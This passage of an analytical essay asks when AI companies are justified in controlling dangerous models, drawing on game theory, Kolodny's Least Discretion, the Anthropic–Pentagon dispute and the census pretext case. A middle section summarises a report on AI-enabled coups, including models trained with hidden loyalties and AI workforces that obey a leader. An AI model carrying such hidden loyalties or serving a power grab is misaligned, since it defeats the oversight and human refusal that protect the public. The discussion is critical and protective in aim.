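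The counterweight argument can be used to defend Anthropic's change to its original promise. If the safest developer stops and the others go on, the others will control the frontier. But the promise was a large part of what made Anthropic different from them. A counterweight that drops its safeguards whenever its rivals do will end up resembling them, which weakens the reason for preferring it.

### When each side cites the other

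A simple example shows when the defence works. Two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. A's leaders estimate how much harm each outcome would do to everyone, not only to their own company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2 | 12 |
| **A races** | 5 | 9 |

B's leaders make the same estimates with the roles reversed, so they expect a loss of 5 if only B races and 12 if only A does. Each group believes it would do less damage in the lead than the other would.

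A does better to race if B races, since 9 is less than 12, and to hold back if B holds back, since 2 is less than 5. The same is true of B, so each is justified in racing only if the other races. Once both are racing, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse, although both agree that the result is 7 points worse than if neither had started.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. With the numbers in the table, each side willingly keeps a promise to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The example would be a prisoner's dilemma if a side that raced alone lost 1 instead of 5, and a promise to hold back would then be worth little unless somebody enforced it.

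Racing gives A the lower expected loss only if the probability *p* that B races is more than one half. A's expected loss is 2(1 − *p*) + 12*p*, or 2 + 10*p*, if it holds back, and 5(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 5 + 4*p*, if it races. If inspectors could tell each company what the other was training, *p* might fall below one half. A would then lose its justification for racing, even if the people at both companies were no better than before.

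Anthropic's leaders therefore had a case for giving up a promise to pause whatever others did, because such a promise risks the worst outcome, 12. They replaced it with the condition that they pause only when they have a significant lead. If A and B both adopt that condition, they never pause together, because they cannot both be ahead, and when they are level neither pauses. A promise to hold back if the other does, with some means of checking, could get them from 9 to 2.

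Developers have sometimes talked as if restraint were possible. When OpenAI announced its new structure in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even at a cost to its investors, to avoid a race. In September 2026, Amodei called for coordination on the pace of progress, and Altman agreed. Developers who say this can't also treat the race as inevitable. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* makes this criticism of Amodei, whose decisions are part of the race he describes. A leader who announces that he will keep going also raises his rivals' estimate of *p*, and so helps create the necessity he uses as a justification.

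None of this proves that mutual restraint is possible now. There are more than two developers, some are in countries that distrust each other, and software is easier to hide than missiles. A's leaders have a good reason to race if they have seriously offered B mutual restraint and B has refused, but until they make that offer, they do not know whether they have that reason.

### A democratic lead over authoritarian states

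Restraint is hardest to arrange between states, so the most serious version of the counterweight argument concerns China. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that powerful AI could make dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do, but AI could replace them. Armed drones could follow every citizen, a model could scan everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty, and chatbots that people have talked to for years could shape their opinions. Since each generation of AI helps build the next, whoever is ahead may also be hard to catch.

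Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He says that he has nothing against China itself, and that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. His standard doesn't favour his own country, because the United States could fail it too. He takes that possibility seriously enough to rank democracies that are competitive in AI second in his list of threats. AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens.

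He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way that would not make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He is less sure what limits to set on autonomous weapons, but worries about having too few "fingers on the button".

This is a good argument for helping democracies defend themselves, but it does not show that a particular company in a democracy should lead. Voters can remove a government, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic or OpenAI, even though both are based in a democracy. Anyone who thinks a company should lead needs a second argument, which does not depend on China, that elected officials and the courts could not direct the technology enough or quickly enough, or that it would be more dangerous in their hands. They may be able to show this. Amodei himself thinks that governments are the bigger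 threat, and private companies can refuse to build tools of repression.

Amodei also puts AI companies on the list, though he admits that it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted. The companies have huge data centres, the best models and the most expertise. Some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could use their products to brainwash them. The main things the companies lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, can control them.

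He deserves credit for saying this, but the remedies he proposes for companies are milder than those he proposes for governments. He wants a taboo against the worst uses of AI by states, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. For companies he recommends scrutiny, and suggests it may be valuable for them to promise publicly not to do certain things, such as stockpiling weapons privately or letting individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The company he heads had publicly promised to pause and gave up that promise within a month of the essay, so this suggestion is not very reassuring.

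His strongest practical proposal is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He believes that China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that those years are the critical ones. If so, export controls are an alternative to racing, because they hold China back without requiring any American company to hurry. Amodei accepts part of this, since he describes the resulting delay as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. The better the controls work, the less a company can appeal to China to excuse its own haste. If they work badly, that appeal is stronger, but the lead it is supposed to protect is also smaller. AISI's finding that a Chinese open-weight model was about five months behind on cyber tasks suggests that the gap is not large.

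Quartz read the essay as saying that AI is such a valuable prize that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is true, it applies to Amodei too. It is a reason to give someone outside the race the power to slow it down, but it hardly shows which competitor should win.

### Everyone is somebody's worse alternative

People who have never met Amodei can judge China by its public record, but it is much harder to say which of several American founders would be worst. Founders who did not trust one another with AI have started four companies. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he distrusted Page and Hassabis, and two of his co-founders came to fear that he might make himself a dictator. Amodei left OpenAI to start a company with more focus on safety. Musk, who by then distrusted Altman, founded xAI in 2023. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman that November and later left to found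 another laboratory.

If four founders each believe that the other three are worse, at most one of them is right. An outsider who knows only that a founder believes this has little reason to think she is the one who is right.

In the two-developer example, A's leaders expect a loss of 12 if B races alone, while B's leaders expect a loss of 5. Both are supposed to be estimating the harm to everyone, so they can't both be right. Suppose a member of the public thinks that A's leaders are right with probability *r* and that otherwise B's are. If only B races, she expects a loss of 12*r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 + 7*r*. If A joins in, the loss is 9, so she should want A to join only if *r* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. If she has no idea which of them is better, she expects a loss of 8.5 from B alone and 9 from both, so she would prefer A to stay out. A's leaders can therefore sincerely believe that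 they are justified in racing while the people they claim to protect have no reason to agree.

Founders usually think they have better evidence than the public because they know their own intentions. They are right, but they know only their current intentions, and nobody else can check them. When Musk said he didn't want to control AGI, Sutskever and Brockman thought he would want to when the time came, though they didn't accuse him of lying.

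Trust in one's own virtue can also bring back the personal reason that the argument was meant to leave out. A founder who says "the safest person should be in charge" gives an impersonal reason. She may believe she is that person because of evidence such as her good intentions, clear conscience and years of worrying about the problem. But if she would not accept the same evidence from a rival, she is really convinced by the fact that the person is herself. Her reasoning then gives the word "my" extra weight, which Kolodny says it must not have, even though her stated reason doesn't include the word.

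One commenter on the emails applies a similar thought to Musk, and suspects that if he had not quarrelled with Page, he would have found some other fault in whoever was ahead, because people like him and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. The commenter predicts that such people will rarely consider joining someone else's project and improving it. Another commenter finds it odd that Musk was so afraid of Hassabis, who seems to have ordinary humanist values. This is speculation about motives, but joining a rival is a real alternative, and a founder who says he only wants the safest project to win should be able to explain why he did not consider it.

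The premise is most convincing when it does not depend on anyone's character. A founder can point out that her board really can dismiss her, that outsiders test her models and publish the results, or that her rival has neither arrangement. Outsiders can check these claims, which would remain true if she resigned. These claims still need scrutiny, since OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

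### How a counterweight becomes the danger

Suppose a company's leaders have met every requirement so far: they sincerely want to prevent a dictatorship, their rival is worse, and they have built a system powerful enough to stop him. Somebody could also use that system to set up a dictatorship.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI-enabled coups are a danger even in established democracies. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. A small group with advanced AI might not need them. The report identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

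The first is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an organisation. A human engineer who receives an illegal order can refuse it, leak it or resign. If AI systems have replaced most of the staff and are trained to obey the leader, no one is left to do any of these things. The second is secret loyalty. Someone who helps train a model could make it serve him while it appears to behave normally, and it would remain loyal to him when a government or an army used it. If that model built later ones, they could inherit the same loyalty. The third is exclusive access. If a few people can use abilities that nobody else has, for example in hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they can plan a coup that others would not foresee and could not resist.

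A group that succeeds in restraining a dangerous rival tends to do so in ways that also make it easier for one of its own leaders to do what they feared the rival would do. The leaders have to move fast to stay ahead, so they replace people with AI. They have to keep their work from the rival, so they limit who knows what the systems can do. They also use each better system internally before anyone else has it, so that the rival can't use it too.

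Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. In 2017 they disagreed, arguing that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. The employees who brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave could have used the same threat to get rid of him. That threat would be weaker if AI did most of the company's work, because the company could then let them leave.

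Good leaders offer only partial protection. Worse leaders may succeed them, a subordinate may tamper with the training, or a government may take over the company and its ready-made tools. The good leaders could also move toward a coup gradually. They might first use the system to block a rival who really was planning one, then delay handing back their emergency powers because the danger had not quite passed.

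The report recommends precautions that a developer could take without falling behind. It could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, even if its own chief executive asks. It could let outside experts examine models for hidden loyalties, and record how its own staff use the most powerful systems. It could also share its strongest AI capabilities with several bodies that check one another, such as different branches of government, so that no small group has them alone. Some of these measures take time and money, and sharing has its own risks. But a system that takes several independent people to operate can still deter a foreign dictator. Leaders who insist on sole control have to explain how that makes the system a better deterrent, and it is difficult to think of an explanation that their rival could not also give.

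## How much power the reason supports

A company's leaders may have a good reason to control a dangerous model and still use that control in ways the reason does not support. Kolodny's condition of Least Discretion addresses this problem. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he says that an official should not use a freedom of choice if she could serve the impersonal reasons for her office equally well without it. A lifeguard may order swimmers out of the water because she has seen a shark, but not because she dislikes their music.

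### Car Wash and Favoritism

In Kolodny's Car Wash case, a boss has good enough business reasons to fire an employee, but also good enough reasons to keep him. The boss tells the employee that he will lose his job unless he washes the boss's car. Most people think this wrongs the employee, but it is hard to explain how. Threats usually wrong people by leaving them with worse options than they are entitled to. But this employee was not entitled to keep his job, and the threat gives him a way to keep it that he would not have had if the boss had simply fired him.

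The boss doesn't violate the Duty to Execute either, because firing the employee and keeping him serve the public interest equally well. Kolodny objects to the boss's reason for the decision. A clean car contributes nothing to efficient production, so the boss could do his job just as well without considering it. By letting it affect his decision, he uses discretion that the office does not need. Least Discretion therefore gives officials a Duty to Exclude improper reasons, even when the decision would otherwise be acceptable.

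Kolodny uses this duty to reinterpret a favourite republican example, the master who treats his servant well only because it pleases him. Republicans think the servant should worry about what would happen if the master's mood changed. Kolodny thinks the master is already misusing his power, because his pleasure could never justify his having it.

In Favoritism, the boss who gives overtime to only one of two identical workers need not have an improper reason. To explain what is wrong with favoring one worker, Kolodny imagines an official who may grant or refuse exemptions. Dee's case is close, and the official honestly decides to grant the exemption. Dum's case is the same in every way the official considers relevant, but she refuses him. The official has already used her judgement on Dee's case, so she would lose nothing by applying the result to Dum's. She would not have to think it through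 again, and Dum would know what to expect. Her freedom to decide differently serves no purpose, so Least Discretion also gives her a Duty to Treat Equally.

Kolodny thinks this duty mainly protects Dum from being subject to the official's personal will, though it may look like a concern for fairness between Dee and Dum. The official could also comply by refusing both of them, but if exemptions do some good, refusing everyone would violate the Duty to Execute.

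### Finding the excess

Least Discretion suggests that a developer that withholds a dangerous model should state the danger, list the powers it needs to address it, and treat every other power as excess.

Suppose a company has a model that can find flaws in software and write attacks on them. Criminals could use it against hospitals and banks before anyone has repaired the flaws. To prevent this, the company has to keep the weights secret, turn away people who would misuse the model or let others steal it, and monitor the users it accepts. It needs these powers only until defenders have repaired the flaws or attackers have an equally good model. If the company's only reason were that AI could be dangerous, nobody could tell which powers it needed or when it should give them up.

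Least Discretion requires the company not to *use* excess powers. Impersonal Justification can also require it to give up a significant power that it could hand over without making anyone less safe.

The danger is a reason to refuse applicants who cannot keep the model secure, but not to refuse applicants because they have criticised the company. Some cases resemble Car Wash. Suppose a hospital's security is borderline, so the company could reasonably accept or refuse it. The company offers access on condition that the hospital's director publicly opposes a new AI law. The hospital is no worse off than if the company had refused it, and the director may welcome the offer. But the company is using a power it holds for everyone's safety to get a political favour.

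When choosing partners, the company should treat like cases alike. If it admits one hospital network, it should admit another with equally important systems and equally good security. If it can support only one, it could draw lots. Applicants also need to know the criteria, and someone outside the company must be able to check its decisions. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for not naming the organisations it added to Project Glasswing, but an auditor could inspect the list in confidence.

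The company may charge for the model like any seller, but restricting access also makes the model scarce, which lets the company raise its price. Suppose it charges $25 for an amount of use that would sell for $10 if several companies offered equally good models. If monitoring and extra security cost $5, the remaining $10 is profit from the restriction. The danger does not justify that $10, which may exclude the small hospitals that most need help.

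The danger of hacking also has no bearing on how the model should discuss abortion or a disputed border. The company still has to decide how the model handles these topics, because even a refusal is a response. But it can choose a rule that leaves little room for its own opinions, such as describing the main positions fairly and helping users argue for any of them. It can then test the model by swapping the names of two parties in a request and comparing the responses. A ban on inventing thousands of fake voters would also be reasonable, but it addresses a different danger, which the company would have to state separately.

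### Using a withheld model to build its successor

A company that withholds a model from everyone else can still use it for its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

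OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention.

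Both companies report on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. High figures may impress investors and low ones may reassure regulators, so it is hard to guess which way any bias would go. An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), found less impressive results. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

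Even with accurate figures of this kind, we would not know how much faster the research goes. Suppose the work Claude leads would otherwise have taken 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, and Claude does not help with anything else. A project would then take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people have to supervise Claude, or higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

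A speed-up of this size could extend a company's lead considerably. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that has no such model, and withholds its model for six months so that defenders can repair their software, while using it internally. At 1.35 times the usual speed, the company makes about eight months' progress while its rival makes six, so its lead grows to about eight months. If it then spends two months testing the new model and fixing its faults instead of making it more capable, it returns to its original lead and has a safer model. If it goes straight on to the next model, its internal use has extended the lead without making anyone safer.

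The company's leaders may answer that a longer lead will let them pause later, when models are more dangerous. This is a good answer if they have said in advance what would make them pause. Otherwise they can repeat it for every model they build.

The purpose of the research also matters. Using the model to repair common software or build better safeguards clearly serves the reason for withholding it. Training a successor that is even better at hacking usually doesn't, since that creates more of the danger the company said it was preventing. The exception is when attackers will soon have such a model anyway and defenders need it first, but then the company has to give it to the defenders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures measure how much research AI does, not what the research is for. Figures on how much computing power goes to each purpose would be more useful, although some research has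 several purposes. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and easier to sell.

The Duty to Treat Equally provides another test. Suppose an outside laboratory with good security asks to use the withheld model to build a stronger one, and the company refuses because the result might be dangerous. The company then has to explain why its own project is different. Better safeguards would be a relevant difference if outsiders could confirm them, but merely owning the model would not.

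### The dispute over military use

Governments have the opposite worry, that a developer might use its control of a model to restrict them. The main example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

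American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

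Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do reliably. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department's spokesman had said that month that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

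Anthropic can make a good case that both limits served impersonal reasons. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and a maker should be able to say what its product cannot safely do. It also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Protecting people from such surveillance is an impersonal reason, since a government that can watch all its critics has much more power over them.

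The form of the limits also helps Anthropic's case. They were fixed in advance and did not depend on whether Amodei approved of a particular operation. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut it down, so the limits were only terms in a contract. Amodei had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The best case against the limits starts from the premise that Anthropic was sincere. If the law on surveillance is out of date, elected representatives in Congress should change it. A company may have a good reason to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but that reason doesn't entitle it to decide which lawful methods an elected government may use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military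 faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, claimed that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in military operations. He later said its leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions worked as Michael described, they would have given the company the case-by-case discretion that a fixed rule avoids.

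The surveillance limit also protected only Americans. A Kenyan has as much interest in privacy as an American does, so under the Duty to Treat Equally, protecting only the American requires a relevant difference between them. Anthropic could say that surveillance by one's own government is especially dangerous because it can prevent citizens from voting that government out. That is a good reason, but it would equally support protecting Kenyans from surveillance by their own government.

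On balance, the limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend, provided it lapses when tests show that a model is reliable enough. The surveillance limit needs a separate justification, because the danger of criminals getting the model does not support it. That limit is acceptable mainly because the government could use another developer's model. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limit, they would in effect have been making law.

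Least Discretion applies to Hegseth as well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held on 27 August that his department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but could not punish Anthropic for its public criticism. This resembles Car Wash, because an official can misuse a power even when either decision would have been permissible. The ban on contractors also went much further than protecting military systems required, since it covered business that had nothing to do with the military. The court found that the statute did not authorise the ban.

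A second court reached a different result under another statute. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by its contract.

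A customer can read a contract and reject it, but may not notice a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. The California court found that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery and that the department tests each one before using it. Testing reduces the problem, but may not reveal every refusal. A developer that wants to limit its own discretion should therefore disclose the refusals it trains into a model as well as its contract terms.

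On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

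### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have already tried to attach a duty to unequal possession of a dangerous technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept international inspections. The treaty's supporters defend this inequality by arguing that nuclear war endangers everyone and becomes more likely as more states have the weapons.

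The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified because it tested one in 1964. India, which first tested one in 1974, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. A cut-off date is a sensible way to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing, but it hardly explains why those five should keep their weapons forever.

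Article VI partly answers this complaint by committing every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This makes the inequality easier to justify as a temporary arrangement that prevents the weapons from spreading while the states that have them negotiate their removal. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five states still have them. Many other members believe the five have failed in their duty, though the five can reply that Article VI sets no date for disarmament.

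If they have failed, that does not entitle everyone else to build nuclear weapons, because twenty more nuclear powers would be dangerous however badly the first five had behaved. But the danger of spreading the weapons is not a reason for the five to keep all of theirs. Any weapons they could safely have negotiated away are excess, and the other members can fairly demand that the five give them up.

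The treaty makes this demand hard to enforce. Inspectors check whether the other members are secretly building weapons, but nobody has the job of checking whether the five are negotiating in good faith. The others once had some leverage because the treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

An AI company that withholds a model until an independent body can take over its decisions makes a similar promise. The promise would be more credible if the company's authority to choose the users expired on a fixed date unless outsiders renewed it. If the company did nothing to help set up the body, a government would have a good reason to give the decisions to someone else, though the company's failure would not make it safe to publish the weights. The company's position is weaker than that of the five nuclear powers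 in one respect. The other members of the treaty agreed to it, and it promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, but most of the people subject to an AI company's decisions have not agreed to any such arrangement.

### Missions that expand

Valliere argues that Kolodny's secondary tempering factors, which include Least Discretion, cannot make even individual offices unobjectionable. One difficulty is that we can recognise excess discretion only by comparing it with the office's purpose, which officeholders can describe more broadly as their power grows.

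Suppose a company wants to keep a hacking model away from criminals. It sells other products to pay for security, gets more data centres to run those products, and lobbies for new power stations to supply the data centres. It then supports politicians who favour the power stations, and trains its model to explain why those politicians are right. Each step may help with the one before, but training a model to argue for power stations has little to do with keeping a hacking model away from criminals. If each of the five steps has an independent 90% chance of helping with the previous one, the chance that they all do is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

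If the company describes its mission as making sure AI benefits humanity, even the last step looks like part of that mission. Employees may sincerely believe this, because they see each decision as it comes up and rarely compare it with the original purpose. It therefore helps to write down the danger before taking power to address it, and to test every later power against that danger rather than against the previous step.

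Organizations should sometimes expand their missions. The charity that became the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine arrived in 1955, it turned to birth defects, where its staff and donations could still do good. But donors could stop giving, and nobody had to live under the charity's decisions. If a company withholds a model because it could be used for hacking, then discovers that it could also help someone make a biological weapon, the company may have a good reason to keep its control, but it would still have to show which powers the new danger requires.

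## How to tell a justification from a pretext

When a company's leaders find a new danger each time an old one passes, they may be right each time, or they may be looking for reasons to keep power they want. Nearly every holder of frontier AI profits from the dangers it warns about, so the leaders' profit cannot distinguish honest warnings from dishonest ones, though people who suspect a pretext often cite it.

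### Three ways to profit from a reason

Imagine a harbour master who can forbid ships to leave when she expects a storm. Only she receives the forecasts, and she also owns the inn where stranded sailors sleep. One evening she closes the harbour, and the inn fills up.

She may have made up the storm. Her stated reason is then a pretext, because it is not the reason on which she acts.

The innkeeper may instead believe in the storm because the belief suits her. The forecast was ambiguous, and if her inn had already been full, she would have taken it to mean a bit of wind. She isn't lying, but her belief depends more on her income than on the weather, so the sailors can't rely on it any more than on a lie.

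Or the forecast may clearly show a storm, and she would have closed the harbour even if she had owned no inn. She still makes money from the closure, but her reason is not a pretext. She closes the harbour because of the storm, and protecting the sailors' lives would be a good enough reason whoever owned the inn.

A justification can be told from a pretext when the danger has ended but the restriction is still profitable. Suppose a harbour master who profits from the local inn closes the harbour because of a storm, and the storm passes while the inn still has empty beds. An honest harbour master lets the ships go. A liar keeps the harbour closed, and someone who deceives herself also keeps it closed, because she has noticed another dark cloud.

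Good reasons and private gains often support the same rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why. When he reviewed costly regulations as a government economist, he expected companies to want fewer of them, but some feared he would get rid of them. He compares this to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle thinks such alliances do best when the "solution" to a serious public problem also moves money to a particular group.

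The bootlegger's profit doesn't make alcohol harmless, so it doesn't refute the Baptists' argument against drinking. It may affect the details of the law, though. A law that closes the bars but leaves smuggling unpunished suits the bootlegger, whereas the Baptists would want to stop both. Yandle also mentions the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into the Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as London's. Buyers may have benefited from a standard width, but that doesn't explain why the standard was London's.

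In AI, the same person can sincerely believe in a safety rule and profit from it. So when a company supports a rule, it is more useful to ask whether its leaders also want the parts that would hurt them than whether they would gain overall.

### What people prefer not to know

The self-deceiving harbour master is the hardest of the three to catch, because she has no secret to discover. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied a simple form of her behaviour in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In one version of their experiment, 19 students each chose between option A, which paid the student $6 and an anonymous partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Fourteen students (74%) gave up a dollar by choosing B.

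In another version, the student still received $6 for A and $5 for B, but did not see what the partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make A better for both people. The student could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 students (44%) did not. Among the 16 whose partners would in fact get less from A, only 6 (38%) chose B.

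The second version only let students avoid learning that they were being selfish. It gave them no new reason to be selfish, yet generosity fell by about half. Many of the students who chose fairly in the first version apparently cared less about the partner than about not seeing themselves as unfair.

These were small samples, but later experiments support the main result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 22 articles, covering more than 6,500 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that people were about 16 percentage points less generous when they could avoid it than when they received it automatically. That is less than half the original 36-point difference.

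Zachary Grossman (2014) found that whether people stay ignorant depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. In his experiment, 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the truth, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

The experiments show that ordinary people avoid inconvenient facts for small rewards, but they don't measure how often executives do so for large ones. The chief executive of an AI company can make a similar choice if she doesn't order a test whose result might oblige her to delay a product. She also has better excuses than the students had, since tests take time and money. But the students were anonymous and had one dollar at stake, while an executive has colleagues who may object, and reporters or a court may later ask why she didn't order the test. She is also more likely to deceive herself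 by interpreting evidence in her own favor than by refusing to see it.

Grossman's result nevertheless suggests that a company can take an easy precaution by running its safety tests on a fixed schedule and sending every result to the whole board. A chief executive who wants to stay ignorant then has to refuse to read a report, instead of just not asking for one.

### Whether motive matters

If a storm really is coming, the sailors might not care why the harbour master closed the harbour. Kolodny's theory partly supports this view. Impersonal Justification concerns what an office does, so good reasons can justify an office even if its occupant never thinks about them. For example, a hospital is right to employ surgeons even if one of them operates only for the money. Similarly, a founder's desire for glory doesn't mean that her company should publish the weights of a dangerous model.

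But Kolodny also requires officials to exclude improper reasons. Suppose the harbour master closes the harbour to put pressure on a captain who owes her money, and a storm happens to arrive that night. As in Car Wash, the captain has a complaint even though the decision was acceptable. That is a reason to discipline or replace the harbour master, but not to abolish her job.

Motives also matter as evidence. The sailors have to worry about the inn only because they can't read the forecasts themselves and depend on her word. Outsiders are often in this position with frontier AI, because they can't examine a model that a company has not released. If they could check the dangers for themselves, much of the argument about whether Amodei or Altman is sincere would no longer matter.

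### The census case

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an official's stated reason is the real one. In 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents feared many immigrants would not return the form, and the places where they lived would then lose money and seats in Congress. States, cities and other groups sued, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

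According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Court found Ross's reason "reasonable and reasonably explained", but contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts reached this conclusion by comparing Ross's explanation with his conduct. In a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, Roberts wrote that Ross had been determined to add the question from the time he took office, had told his staff to make it happen, had waited while they looked for another agency that would ask for the data, and had eventually approached the Attorney General himself. Roberts also wrote that Ross's department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request", as quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*.

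The Department of Justice also turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data. An agency that really needed the data would have wanted to hear about the alternatives.

Roberts inferred the pretext without a confession, because Ross had made his decision before he had the reason for it and neither department behaved as if it cared about voting rights data. Roberts also accepted that officials often have political reasons in addition to the ones they state, and he did not think this was enough to overturn their decisions. The honest harbour master's justification would therefore not count as a pretext under his approach.

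A court can reject even a reasonable decision if the official made up the reason given for it. Roberts explains in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) that agencies have to give "genuine justifications for important decisions" so that courts and the public can scrutinise them. Scrutinising a made-up reason does nothing to control what the official does.

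The ruling was narrow. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court divided 5–4 and sent the decision back to Ross's department. It did not forbid the question, which the government dropped a few weeks later as the deadline for printing the forms passed. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenting justices worried that opponents of any decision could now challenge it just by alleging a pretext. Their worry was reasonable, because an opponent can make almost any official's motives look suspicious.

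Roberts also had internal emails and memos. The public rarely sees such documents from an AI company unless somebody sues it, as Musk sued OpenAI, and a private company has no general duty to give the public its reasons. So outsiders usually have to judge by the holders' visible actions.

### Five tests of conduct

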